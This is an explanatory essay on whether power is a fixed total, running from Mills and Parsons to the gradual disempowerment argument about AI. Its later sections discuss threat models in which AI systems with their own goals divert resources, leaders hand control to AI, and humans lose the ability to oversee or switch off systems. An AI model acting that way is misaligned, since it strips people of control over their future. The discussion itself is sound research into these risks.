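# Can humanity lose power without anyone gaining it? Fixed-total and variable-total views of power and AI disempowerment

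## What it means for the total of power to be fixed

In social and political theory, power is the capacity to bring about what one wants, often by getting other people to act. Theorists disagree about whether a society has a fixed amount of it. If the total is fixed, one party can gain power only if another loses it. If the total can change, everyone can gain or lose power at once, just as everyone can have more food after a good harvest and less after a bad one. Humanity could then lose power without anyone gaining it.

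The best-known dispute over whether the total of power is fixed was between the American sociologists C. Wright Mills and Talcott Parsons. Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small and irresponsible class was accumulating the real power in the United States. Parsons replied in 1957 that Mills had ignored how power is produced, which societies must do before anyone can divide it, as with wealth. The idea of a fixed total is very old. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (2011), the political scientist James Read finds it in Thucydides, in Machiavelli and in traditional Javanese thought, which the historian Benedict Anderson summed up as "The quantum of power in the universe is constant." Anderson suspected that the idea of a variable total did not arise in Europe before the Industrial Revolution.

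The debate now extends to artificial intelligence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans may gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. They mention AI systems, the state and a few people as possible gainers.

### Power-to and power-over

Two meanings of "power" recur throughout the literature. Power-to is the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not anyone else is overruled. A village that can drain its marsh has power-to. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, which is close to the definition the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in 1957. A landlord who can make a tenant leave has power over the tenant.

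Choosing between these meanings does not settle whether the total is fixed, even if power-to seems able to grow and power-over seems fixed. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes is a useful example because he defined power in two ways, one seeming to fit each view of the total. In the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he defines a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good." This definition mentions nobody else. Riches, eloquence and friends all count as power, and two neighbours can both acquire more of them in the same year. In *The Elements of Law*, which he wrote in 1640, he instead reasons that one man's power hinders another's, so that power is "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal powers cancel out.

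The philosopher Sandra Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, calls the harsher statement the "positionality claim" and illustrates it with two people racing for an apple. The faster runner gets it, and the slower runner's speed achieves nothing, however fast they are.

If each runner's power is their speed minus the other's, the total is always zero. A runner with a speed of 5 has +2, and one with a speed of 3 has −2. If both fall ill and lose 2 units of speed each, these values don't change. Counted this way, the runners can never both lose power, however slow they become. This follows from the method of counting, so no observation of runners could confirm or refute it.

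Read and Field explain the two statements differently. Read thinks Hobbes made both deliberately, so that readers would recognise themselves in the neutral definition before he showed them what people do to one another where goods are scarce and law is weak. Field thinks he changed his mind. On Field's reading, the powers of individuals mostly cancel out in 1640, but by 1651 they accumulate, because people attach themselves to whoever already has followers, and the greatest human power is the one compounded from the powers of many. The slower runner may now get the apple, because he has friends who will block the track or money to buy the fruit. Field also points out that even in 1640 Hobbes normally used the word "power" for the abilities themselves, and used the comparison to explain who wins.

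On either reading, the definition leaves the total open. Circumstances can fix it, as with a single apple or a race with no bystanders. The same holds for power-over, which looks more competitive than it has to be. Read cites the international relations scholar David Baldwin, who noted that A's ability to get B to do something can rise at the same time as B's ability to get A to do it. When two countries begin to trade heavily, for example, each becomes able to hurt the other by stopping. Power-to can also have a fixed total when the thing people want is in fixed supply, such as a presidency.

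Some theorists doubt that power-to and power-over are separate concepts. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that power-to also refers to social relations, which makes the two aspects of a single concept. Both terms are needed whether or not this is right. The philosopher Peter Morriss, who treats power as power-to throughout, rejects the fixed-total view in a few lines, and Read complains that the problem hardly arises on those terms. It becomes difficult only when we ask how one party's power-over affects another party's power-to, as when the landlord's right to evict takes away the tenant's ability to stay.

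### Constant-sum, variable-sum and the games they are named after

Power is constant-sum if its total is fixed, so that every gain by one holder comes with matching losses by others. This is more often called "zero-sum", because the gains and losses add up to zero. Power is variable-sum if the total can grow or shrink. A change is then positive-sum when holders gain together, and negative-sum when they lose together without an equivalent gain by anyone else.

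The constant-sum view holds that the total of power never changes, while the variable-sum view holds only that it sometimes does. Read insists that a good variable-sum theory must allow for situations in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, so a coup in which a general takes over a president's powers intact is no evidence against Parsons. One clear case of power lost with no gainer would refute the constant-sum view. But establishing such a case would require a way of adding power up, and measures of power exist only for narrow settings, such as the voting power of committee members.

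The vocabulary of fixed totals comes from game theory, which can cause confusion because the payoffs in a game are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a player prefers each outcome, rather than amounts of money, land or power. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* illustrates the difference with matching pennies. Alice and Bob simultaneously say "heads" or "tails", and Alice wins if the words match, while Bob wins if they differ. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, every outcome adds up to 1. If all of Alice's numbers are multiplied by 100, the outcomes add up to 100 when she wins and 1 when she loses. The sum is no longer constant, but the game is the same because neither player's preferences have changed. The sum of utilities is meaningless without a way to compare one person's utilities with another's. The players' interests remain completely opposed after the rescaling, since no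 outcome is better for both players than any other.

The total amount of power can be fixed without any such opposition. Only one candidate can become president, so an election is zero-sum in that office, but the losing candidate, like everyone else, may still much prefer a competent rival to a reckless one. Patients gladly hand control to surgeons. In the comments on the essay, its author endorses the wording "zero sum in X", which requires a speaker to name the thing whose total is supposed to be fixed.

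Jacob Stavrianos proved in 2021 that, under one formal measure of power, strictly opposed players can together hold more power than the fixed prize they are playing for. A player's power under this measure is the best result they could get against the moves the others are actually making. When two beginners play chess, either could win by playing well against the other's mistakes, so both have the power to win even though only one of them can do it. The surplus disappears when every player is already making the best reply to the others.

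So a fixed total of power does not imply that whatever benefits those who gain power harms everyone else. Rising comfort also does not show that nobody has lost power, because people can become richer and safer while losing it.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Much of the disagreement about humans losing power comes down to three claims, each of which is plausible when taken alone:

1. The total of power is fixed.
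2. Only people and human groups hold power.
3. Humans as a whole can lose power.

The total of power is *T* = *H* + *N*, where *H* is the power that people and human groups hold and *N* is the power that anything else holds. If the total is fixed, *T* never changes. If only humans hold power, *N* is always zero. If both are true, *H* always equals *T*, so *H* never changes either, and humans as a whole cannot lose power.

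Suppose instead that the total is fixed and humans as a whole lose power. Then *H* falls while *T* stays the same, so *N* must rise, and something that is not a person or a human group now holds power. The remaining combination is that only humans hold power and humans as a whole lose some. Then *N* stays at zero and *T* falls with *H*, so the total is not fixed.

Most of the theorists in the old debate give up the fixed total:

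- Parsons gives it up because a society can create power by trusting its leaders with it, and can destroy power by withdrawing that trust.
- Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, gives it up because in her account power appears when people act together and vanishes when they disperse.
- Michael Mann, a historical sociologist, gives it up for the power that people have jointly over nature or over outsiders.
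- Anthony Giddens, another sociologist, gives it up because power enables people as well as constraining them.
- Niklas Luhmann, a German theorist of social systems, follows Parsons in treating growth in power as a gain for the system as a whole.

Mills's view, at least as Parsons described it, is that the total of power is fixed, so his followers must reject one of the other two claims. Those who think only humans hold power must deny that humanity as a whole can lose any, and will look for the people who are gaining it. Those who accept that humanity can lose power must also accept that something other than a human group can hold it.

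Counting an AI system as a power-holder, meaning something that has power rather than something that people use, requires more than it may seem to. Read uses an example from John Locke, who said that fire has the power to melt gold. Nobody thinks that this power comes at the gold's expense, and Read's explanation is that the question of gains and losses cannot arise until there are agents who desire, deliberate and choose. He is inclined to deny power even to animals. By that standard, an AI system would have to be much more than a very effective machine to count as a power-holder. A theorist who counts any reliable capacity to produce effects as power would include AI systems at once, but would also have to include Locke's fire.

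Anyone who doubts that power can be totalled at all also has a way out of the puzzle. If no total exists, the claim that it is fixed is not true, and the other two claims can both be true. "Humans as a whole lose power" then has to mean something like "every person and every human group loses some", which one can check for each person and group without adding anything up.

### Where lost power can go

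The table uses invented units to help distinguish the possible outcomes. A company or ministry is a human group as long as people in it direct what it does, so the institutions column includes only power that no person in the institution directs. For simplicity, that column starts at zero.

| Outcome | Most people | A small human group | Institutions nobody directs | AI systems | All humans | Total |
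|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A human group gains | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| AI systems gain | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Institutions gain | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Nobody gains | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A human group gains, the total shrinks | 30 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 65 |

Most people end up with 30 units in every case, so they can't tell from their own loss where the power went. Assuming that somebody must have taken it is a natural mistake. Read mentions a similar one, which the political scientist Keith Dowding named the "blame fallacy": inferring that if one party is powerless, another must be powerful enough to be stopping it. Dowding answers that a group can be powerless all on its own.

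If one human group gains all the power that other people lose, humanity as a whole has lost none. Power has moved from many people to a few, which may be a catastrophe for the many, but it is wrong to describe this as humanity losing power. If AI systems or undirected institutions gain the power instead, or if nobody does, humanity has lost 60 units and no human group has gained them.

Arguments most often leave out the case in the last row, where the small group gains 15 units while humans as a whole lose 35. Read allows for this when he notes that an irresponsible elite might grow more powerful while the society around it loses power overall. Finding a winner therefore does not show that the total was fixed, since the winner may have gained only a fraction of what the others lost.

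The remedy also differs from row to row. If a small group holds the missing 50 units, everyone else can in principle take them back by votes, taxes or revolt, but if nobody holds them, people would have to build that power up again.

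## What the gradual disempowerment argument says about who loses and who gains

Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025. Most of their paper explains how humans could lose influence. They write much less about who would gain it, and some passages allow that nobody would. Critics have pressed them on this because the answer determines whether the argument describes a new danger or a slower route to rule by a few.

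### From human labour to human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states today are too large for anyone to control outright, yet mostly produce things people want, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought. A firm needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people who repeat its stories. A government that ruins its population therefore weakens itself, whatever its leaders think of democracy. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

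Advanced AI would end the dependence. If machines can do a job better and more cheaply, employers who keep human workers will lose business to those who don't, so the change can spread even if everyone regrets it. In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in January 2026, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said he expects that once machines are better surgeons than people, putting a human in charge will look as reckless as letting a child operate.

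People who lose their work also lose some of their deliberate control. Without wages they have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep representing its citizens. Duvenaud thinks such a state might even do better by ignoring them. Citizens living on a state income would have the time and motive to campaign for larger payments, and a government that kept raising the payments would fall behind harsher rivals.

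The cultural part of the argument is about which ideas survive. In the past, a group whose customs were harmful enough died out or copied its neighbours. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex, as an example. If machines produce most culture and increasingly exchange it with one another, ideas that are bad for people can spread without weakening their producers.

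AI systems would also follow incentives that already work against people. Many viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and its makers know this, but those who switch to something better lose their audience. An AI that faithfully follows instructions doesn't change that incentive. So the argument does not require AI systems that disobey or seek power, and Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment.

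Finally, a loss of human influence in one domain can worsen the loss in others. A country might pass laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and swaying public opinion. If the laws then weaken, the companies earn more and can lobby harder. Kulveit and colleagues think this could continue until humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and that the loss could be permanent.

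### Losing a share and losing an amount

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans grow richer, but their share of the economy shrinks until they hardly affect its direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. The figures below are invented and measure resources, which are only one source of power.

| Outcome | Under human control | Everything else | Total | Human share |
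|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Relative disempowerment | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10% |
| Absolute disempowerment in a growing economy | 20 | 2,980 | 3,000 | under 1% |
| Absolute disempowerment in a collapse | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Shares add up to 100%, so when one party's share falls, another's must rise. Relative disempowerment is therefore constant-sum in shares, however fast the economy grows. But the share humans lose need not go to anyone who can use it. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in his 2025 essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could push the wages of AI systems down to the cost of running them, so they would spend everything they earned on computing power. Much of the economy's output would then go toward maintaining machines, while the people who owned the surplus decided what the machines were used for. A commenter objected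 that some AI systems, like some companies, would earn more than they cost, invest the difference and build lasting advantages.

Whether relative disempowerment is a loss of power depends on the kind of power. Humans with 300 units instead of 100 can bring about more than before, so their power-to may well have grown, but they have lost the ability to decide what the economy as a whole does. The researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post in which Kulveit and colleagues announced the paper, noted that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, for example, and few people now regard that as bad. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats a shrinking share as harmful in itself, but it is a weaker guide to the AI case, because the people who gained power relative to the aristocrats were human.

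Absolute disempowerment means that people have less power than before, whether or not the total grows. In Duvenaud's version, the economy is growing. He expects most people to live in comfort for a long time while the machine economy expands around them. Then something basic, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce. A small group of people living on an acre of land may look "criminally decadent" if the same resources could run millions of virtual beings, and a property tax could be enough to push them off it. He compares them to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. Unless a single government protects the jungle, some neighbour will always have a reason to take the last of it.

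In that scenario, humans become poorer while total resources grow, and something else uses what humans lose. Only the collapse has no gainer, and it leaves humans with everything that remains. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with economies that thrive without people, so even their worst economic case doesn't involve resources vanishing. If power can vanish in their account, it must do so through something other than a loss of resources.

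### A transfer or a disappearance

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI and power usually fear that a few humans will end up with most of it. They add that a great deal of power may pass to AI systems, at the expense of humans in general. This would be a transfer of power, as is the story of companies that lobby their way to greater wealth, although there the companies gain.

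Other statements of the argument describe a loss of influence without saying that anyone gains it. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, warns of an "incremental erosion of human influence". It describes disempowered humans as unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which could be true even if nothing else could do so either. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that civilisation might head towards outcomes "that no one wants", probably growth for its own sake. If no one wants an outcome, its occurrence is poor evidence that anyone had the power to choose it.

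The paper leaves open which of the two descriptions is right. Its main conclusion holds either way, since people who cannot influence their future are in the same position whether or not something else can. But the answer matters for the theory of power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats AI empowerment and human disempowerment as separate ideas and asks what would have to be true for AI's gain to cause humanity's loss. Gradual disempowerment raises the converse possibility that humans lose power to a process in which AI systems do most of the work and gain no power.

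### Whether the people at the top would lose too

Davidson doubts the argument shows that everyone would lose power. He thinks its most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) or end with a few humans holding power.

Davidson argues that when wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned good wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to people. He agrees that wealth would become severely concentrated, because few people own much capital. He also argues that people with money would keep some control over culture, since they would still be its customers.

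Davidson is most sceptical of the argument as it applies to the state. He argues that perhaps a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the dominant countries. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power, and a group that small could agree to prevent it. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI is well aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He had spent a couple of days on the paper and called his notes very rough, so the figure is best read as "much less likely".

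Kulveit replied beneath the essay that formal power can stop being real power. In the thirteenth century, English kings had a large say over customs duties and could use the revenue. The tax authority still collects revenue in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say in how the state raises or spends it. Kulveit also rejects the idea of a few dozen people controlling a state, arguing that the person nominally in charge of an organisation often serves it more than directs it.

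If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving decisions they no longer shape, and humans will have lost power to an institution that nobody directs. If the systems serve a president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't notice their loss of influence and change the systems' goals, and why systems that served the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit has described a possible end state, but his reply contains little about how it would come about despite officials who wanted to stop it.

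The comparison with kings also has a weakness. One commenter pointed out that kings did not give up their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and Parliament overthrew James II. Most of the power the kings lost went to Parliament and its ministers. The history shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but in this case humans still held the power.

In the same exchange, another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly give up power by accepting a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over their domain. Leaders who refused would risk falling behind those who accepted. Davidson described something similar while trying to make the strongest case for a view he doubts. In Davidson's scenario, firms hand their affairs to AI systems that divert almost everything to worthless ends of their own, because handing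 over control still helps a firm gain on its human rivals.

Suppose two rivals each control 50 units. One hands control to such systems and keeps 30, the other falls to 10, and the AI systems end up with 60. The first rival has less than before, but it looks like a winner if compared only with the second, because its share of what humans still control has risen from half to three quarters. Davidson found the story coherent but thought it unlikely that culture would change so drastically. The story also relies on AI with its own goals, which supports his claim that the argument depends heavily on misalignment.

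Duvenaud responds to the point about ownership with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they missed most of the new wealth. Humans might similarly own a vast machine economy that they neither understood nor ran. He doubts that highly productive and persuasive AI systems would lack legal personhood forever, and their share would probably grow once they could own property. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep a small income from the machine economy indefinitely.

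Duvenaud also told 80,000 Hours that the process would probably not stay gradual. He expects that once people have lost much of their connection to the state, something faster will follow, such as a coup or a cartel-like government. Someone gains power in a coup, and the winners may well be human. He therefore expects gradual disempowerment to often prepare the way for a seizure of power, which puts him closer to Davidson than their disagreement about the end state suggests.

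### Later accounts of the same process

Writers who describe a similar process disagree about where the power goes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe firms and armies that adopt AI one sensible decision at a time, because anyone who refuses falls behind. People forget how to do the work, and turning the systems off becomes impractical. Nobody seizes power, but the process ends by "leaving effective control in the hands of AIs". In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people keep their votes and formal authority, while actual power moves to optimisation processes that run whether or not humans take part. This recipient is vaguer, and it is harder to say whether a process can have power than whether an AI system can.

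Other papers describe a loss with no recipient. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. No one holds this capacity alone, and no one designed it. People wear it down through many local decisions to delegate, each of which may be reasonable. It can shrink without passing to anyone, as a language can lose its last speakers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes disempowerment as a narrowing of the actions people can take to influence social systems. A narrower range of actions for people does not imply a wider range for anything else. The study predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against independent AI systems, so the first gains may well go to other people.

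The 2025 notes *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* separate two questions that the word "transfer" combines, namely whether the new holders of power are human and how many of them there are. In power concentration, a small number of actors end up with most power, while in a power shift many actors do, none of them human. According to the notes, gradual disempowerment could lead to either. The notes grew out of exchanges with Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper and sees the weakening of checks and balances as the main cause of power concentration. Those checks include elections and the spread of money, military force and access to the truth among many people.

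The conference paper *Position* does not provide a measure for telling these outcomes apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Without one, people might not notice a decline in human control until they had already given up their authority.

Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) comes closer to a measure. It represents effective human agency at any moment as a number between 0 (no meaningful agency) and 1 (strong human influence). Agency here is people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have it without supervising every action. The number shows only which direction is better, and the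 paper gives no calibrated scale or threshold below which humans count as disempowered.

They also separate the amount of agency people have from the chance of losing it for good. Low agency today may be temporary, so disempowerment is permanent only if people no longer have any realistic means of getting their influence back. Let *Q* be the probability that humans keep or recover meaningful agency, given some hazardous process. The probability of permanent loss is then 1 − *Q*. A society could have little agency but a high *Q* if its institutions still allowed people to take control back, or considerable agency but a low *Q* if it were about to give those institutions up.

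The paper describes the loss in both ways. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the path to permanent disempowerment begins with a "transfer of consequential authority", but also that formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared. These can both be true, because the right to decide and the ability to shape what happens are different things. When a bank replaces its loan officers with software that applies a fixed rule, the decision passes to the software, but the officers' freedom to make an exception for a good customer may pass to no one.

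A fall in human agency from 0.9 to 0.2 does not show whether AI systems have gained power, because the scale has no entry for them. Sienicki and Sienicki compare AI with human control elsewhere, through a gap *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), where *C*(AI) stands for what AI systems can do that matters and *C*(control) for people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever *C*(AI) grows faster than *C*(control), so it can widen even while human control improves, much as people can grow richer while their share of the total shrinks. They add that neither term has an agreed measure, so for now the gap is a way of thinking about the problem that nobody can calculate.

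They also leave open how influence is distributed among people. A society where millions of voters can each change a little and one where a hundred people decide everything might score the same or very differently, depending on how the assessor weighs the few against the many. If the assessor asks only whether some humans are in control, the agency score could stay near 1 even if almost everyone lost their own agency.

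## Mills and the view that one party's gain of power is another's loss

C. Wright Mills would have been suspicious of accounts in which humans lose influence and nothing gains it. He thought that people who blame events on forces beyond anyone's control often excuse a small group who could have decided otherwise. His work offers the best case for expecting that when people lose power, another party gains it. It is less clear that he thought the total amount of power was fixed, although Parsons read him that way.

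### The command posts of American society

In *The Power Elite*, Mills (1956) defined the elite as the political, economic and military circles that share in decisions of national importance. Their members ran the largest corporations, the executive branch of government and the armed forces. He defined the powerful as those who can realise their will even if others resist it, an idea that goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. He thought power belongs to positions more than to people, and wrote that the hundred most powerful men in America would be powerless without their posts.

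Mills traced how these positions came together. In the early nineteenth century the economy consisted of many small producers and the government was weak, so no group had much power. After the Civil War big corporations took the lead, and some bought senators and judges. During the 1930s Franklin Roosevelt's government balanced business against farmers and organised labour, which put politicians in charge for a while. During the Second World War, corporate executives entered government to run war production, and they stayed. Generals gained a permanent place beside them during the cold war.

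None of this required a plot, because as the three hierarchies grew, a decision in one had larger effects on the other two, which gave their leaders reason to coordinate. These leaders also came from similar families, had attended similar colleges and moved between the hierarchies' top jobs. One of Mills's examples of the inner core is an admiral who is also a banker and a lawyer and heads a federal commission.

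In *The Structure of Power in American Society*, a lecture he published in 1958, Mills described what everyone else had lost. Congress, the unions and the farm lobbies still bargained with one another, but mostly over their shares of what already existed. They had little say over war, peace and economic slumps. In the spring of 1955, for example, Congress gave up all debate over Formosa (now Taiwan), although the crisis there bordered on war. Ordinary people had lost more. Many had once made their living from a farm or shop they owned, but their successors depended on jobs that a corporation could end. In the democratic ideal, ordinary people also formed publics, groups that discussed an issue until one view won and then saw their representatives act on it. Mills thought these publics had largely become audiences for the mass media.

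The idea that gains and losses of power match is most convincing for decisions like these. If a president and a few advisers decide whether to drop an atomic bomb, Congress and the voters do not. When more people take part in the decision, each has a smaller say.

Domhoff (2006), in *Mills's The Power Elite, 50 Years Later*, judged that Mills was mostly right about the top of American society and mostly wrong about the rest. Domhoff, a sociologist, thinks Mills overestimated the power of the generals, whom civilian leaders dismiss when they disagree, and overlooked the resources of people lower down. Black Southerners used their own churches and colleges to build a movement that changed federal law. Yet this correction partly supports the idea that one party's gain is another's loss, because after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 rich white Southerners could no longer use the Democratic Party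 to keep Black people powerless.

### Measuring power by who wins

Under Robert Dahl's definition, A has power over B if B acts differently because of A, whether or not B loses anything. A teacher who gets a pupil to practise the violin has power over the pupil, who may end up more capable. Read shows how researchers turned this neutral definition into a fixed-total one when they tried to apply it.

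To apply it, they had to know what B would otherwise have done. Nearly all of them assumed that B would have followed B's own preferences or interests, so they looked for disputes in which A and B wanted different things and checked who got their way. The political scientist Nelson Polsby thought direct conflict came closest to an experimental test of power. Dahl proposed testing for a ruling elite in a similar way, by finding the decisions on which its preferences ran against those of other groups and seeing whether it regularly prevailed. Dahl and Polsby concluded that power in America was unequal but that no single group won on every important matter.

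This way of measuring fixes the total in advance. Suppose a town has ten disputes in a year, of which local businesses win six and residents win four. If the businesses had won one more, the residents would have won one fewer. The wins always add up to ten, so the tally would not change if the town learned to build sewers or lost the ability to collect taxes, though either would greatly affect what its people could do.

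Dahl's critics accepted the link between power and conflict and looked for conflicts that he had missed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that some groups win by keeping an issue from coming to a decision. If a council never debates factory smoke because everyone knows the owner would object, there is no recorded defeat for the residents.

Lukes (1974), in *Power: A Radical View*, added that a group can shape what other people want, so that they never object. He thinks that power is most effective when it is least observable. A tenant who has learned to see the landlord's rule as natural will not start a dispute that anyone could count. To cover such cases, Lukes defined A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests.

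Read concludes that this definition practically requires a zero-sum view, because it assumes the two sides' interests are opposed. This conclusion goes slightly too far if the question is about amounts of power. A company that sells a useless medicine acts against its customers' interests but may barely change their power. The definition does rule out benefiting from being under another's power, so the violin teacher would have no power over the pupil.

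In his expanded edition of 2005, Lukes redefined social power as an agent's ability to bring about significant effects by furthering their own interests or by affecting the interests of others, for better or worse. He kept his earlier notion of power as a special case, which he called domination.

Read explains the change by arguing that the old definition undermined the cause it was meant to serve. People who want to overthrow their oppressors need power over them, and some power over one another, as when a union disciplines members who work through a strike. If all power harms those subject to it, a successful revolt can only replace one group of dominators with another. On Read's account, the French philosopher Michel Foucault was willing to accept that conclusion, but Lukes's book makes little sense without the hope of something better.

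### Elections and rival states

The fixed-total view fits best where the prize is fixed. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker proposed treating democratic politics as a purely zero-sum game. He knew the participants also have common interests, but leaving these out let him concentrate on how to win.

One of his results is that if winners can gain only what losers lose, a coalition should be just large enough to win, because each extra member reduces the others' shares. In a legislature of 100 members where each loser gives up one unit and the winners share the proceeds, a coalition of 51 divides 49 units, almost one each. A coalition of 90 divides 10 units, about a ninth each, and a unanimous coalition gains nothing, because there are no losers.

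Read objects that this assumes the rules of the contest maintain themselves. A defeated party accepts the result only if it expects to be able to compete again. Rivals have to build and protect that assurance together, and if they fail, both may lose the ability to govern by winning votes. So although one party's gain in seats is another's loss, all the parties can gain or lose together depending on whether elections survive.

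Robert Gilpin, a scholar of international relations, applied the fixed-total view to states in 1975, writing that "one state's gain of power is by necessity another's loss." He did not think the same of wealth. Two countries can both grow richer through trade, but if one grows faster, the balance of power shifts towards it. The reasoning is based on war, where an army is strong or weak only compared with the army it faces.

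One example in Mills's history fits Gilpin's view. Two world wars ruined Germany and Japan and ended Britain's leading position, while New York and Washington became the economic and political capitals of the West. In this case, it would have been right to ask who was rising when several great powers declined at once.

Gilpin's rule holds as long as power means the prospect of winning a war against the other states. If an epidemic leaves every government unable to collect taxes or keep its roads open, their military ranking may stay the same, but each can do less than before and none has gained what the others lost. Read does not settle how far the argument from war applies inside a country, where violence is possible but most politics happens without it.

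### Parsons's charge

In *The Distribution of Power in American Society*, a review of *The Power Elite*, Parsons (1957) mainly objected that Mills saw power only as a means for one group to get what it wants by preventing another from getting what it wants. Parsons thought that power is also a resource that a society uses to pursue common goals, a view he later developed by comparing power with money. He did not deny that people compete for power, but he distinguished the power of A over B, which is zero-sum when the amount is fixed, from the power that A and B have together (see *collective and distributive power*).

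Parsons also disputed Mills's facts in his review. Mills thought that a military outlook had come to dominate the government. Parsons countered with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was reluctant to join Britain and France in using force against Egypt. Scott (2017), in *Parsons's Critique of the Power Elite Thesis*, places Parsons close to Dahl and Polsby, who also rejected Mills's picture of America. But Dahl and Polsby measured power by who won conflicts, so Parsons's objection to Mills's concept of power applies to them too.

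Part of the charge is fair. Mills's definition of the powerful refers to overcoming resistance, and his examples of what the elite can do mostly concern wars, bombs, and creating or ending jobs. When he compares the three circles, he says that the military has gained the most and professional politicians have lost the most. He writes much more about who commands a government agency than about what the agency enables a country to do.

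But Mills did not think that the means of power were fixed. He wrote that those available to decision makers had "increased enormously" in the economy, the state and the military. He repeatedly describes them as both enlarged and centralised, which are different changes. Caesar, he wrote, could do less with Rome than Napoleon could with France, and Napoleon less than Lenin with Russia. By his own time, he wrote, even a temporary American administration could destroy great cities in a single night.

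If an elite's power rose from 20 units to 150 while everyone else's fell from 80 to 50, total power would double. Other people's losses could account for only 30 of the 130 units the elite gained. Mills's claims about the rise of the elite and the decline of the public could all be true in such a society.

A defender of Parsons could reply that means of power are not the same as power. American and Soviet bombs partly cancelled each other out, as equal powers do in Hobbes's early account. This reply works for the rivalry between the two governments, but less well for the people the bombs threatened. A government that can destroy a city in a night has an ability that Caesar lacked, and it did not take that ability from an earlier ruler.

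Mills also described times when nobody held the power to direct events. In his 1958 lecture, he wrote that in some societies countless people change the social structure through countless small actions, without anyone deciding on the result. He called this drift, giving the example of a free market shaped by the choices of many entrepreneurs and consumers. As organisations grew and decisions moved to the top, a few people gained a power to direct these changes that nobody had held before. If such power can arise, it can presumably also disappear when decisions are dispersed again, although Mills did not pursue that possibility.

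Mills explicitly declined to claim that an elite shapes events in every period, and wrote that the extent of its power varies through history. The law that every gain of power requires an equal loss is therefore more Parsons's reconstruction than Mills's theory. Mills did claim that in the America of his time, a small circle's gain and the public's loss were part of the same development.

According to Bhadra's *The Political Sociology of C. Wright Mills* (1978), Mills replied in *The Sociological Imagination* (1959) that Parsons's theory leads us to assume that virtually all power is legitimate. Mills imagined a perfectly disciplined society whose subordinates cannot leave their roles but share none of their rulers' values. Such a society would look orderly, but its order would not be evidence of consent. Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, likewise found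 Parsons's treatment at least as partisan as the view it was meant to replace.

### Weakness that nobody causes

Anyone who looks for winners risks committing Dowding's blame fallacy, which is to blame a group's weakness on an oppressor who doesn't exist. Dowding argues that many such groups are weak because their members struggle to act together, even when nobody opposes them.

Suppose 1,000 households in a valley would each gain 50 dollars from a flood wall that costs 20,000 dollars. An equal share of the cost is only 20 dollars, but each household would rather let the others pay, so nobody builds the wall. The valley floods, though nobody has exercised power over the households. A firm that repairs flooded houses may profit, but that doesn't mean it kept the wall from being built, because people can benefit from a weakness they did nothing to produce.

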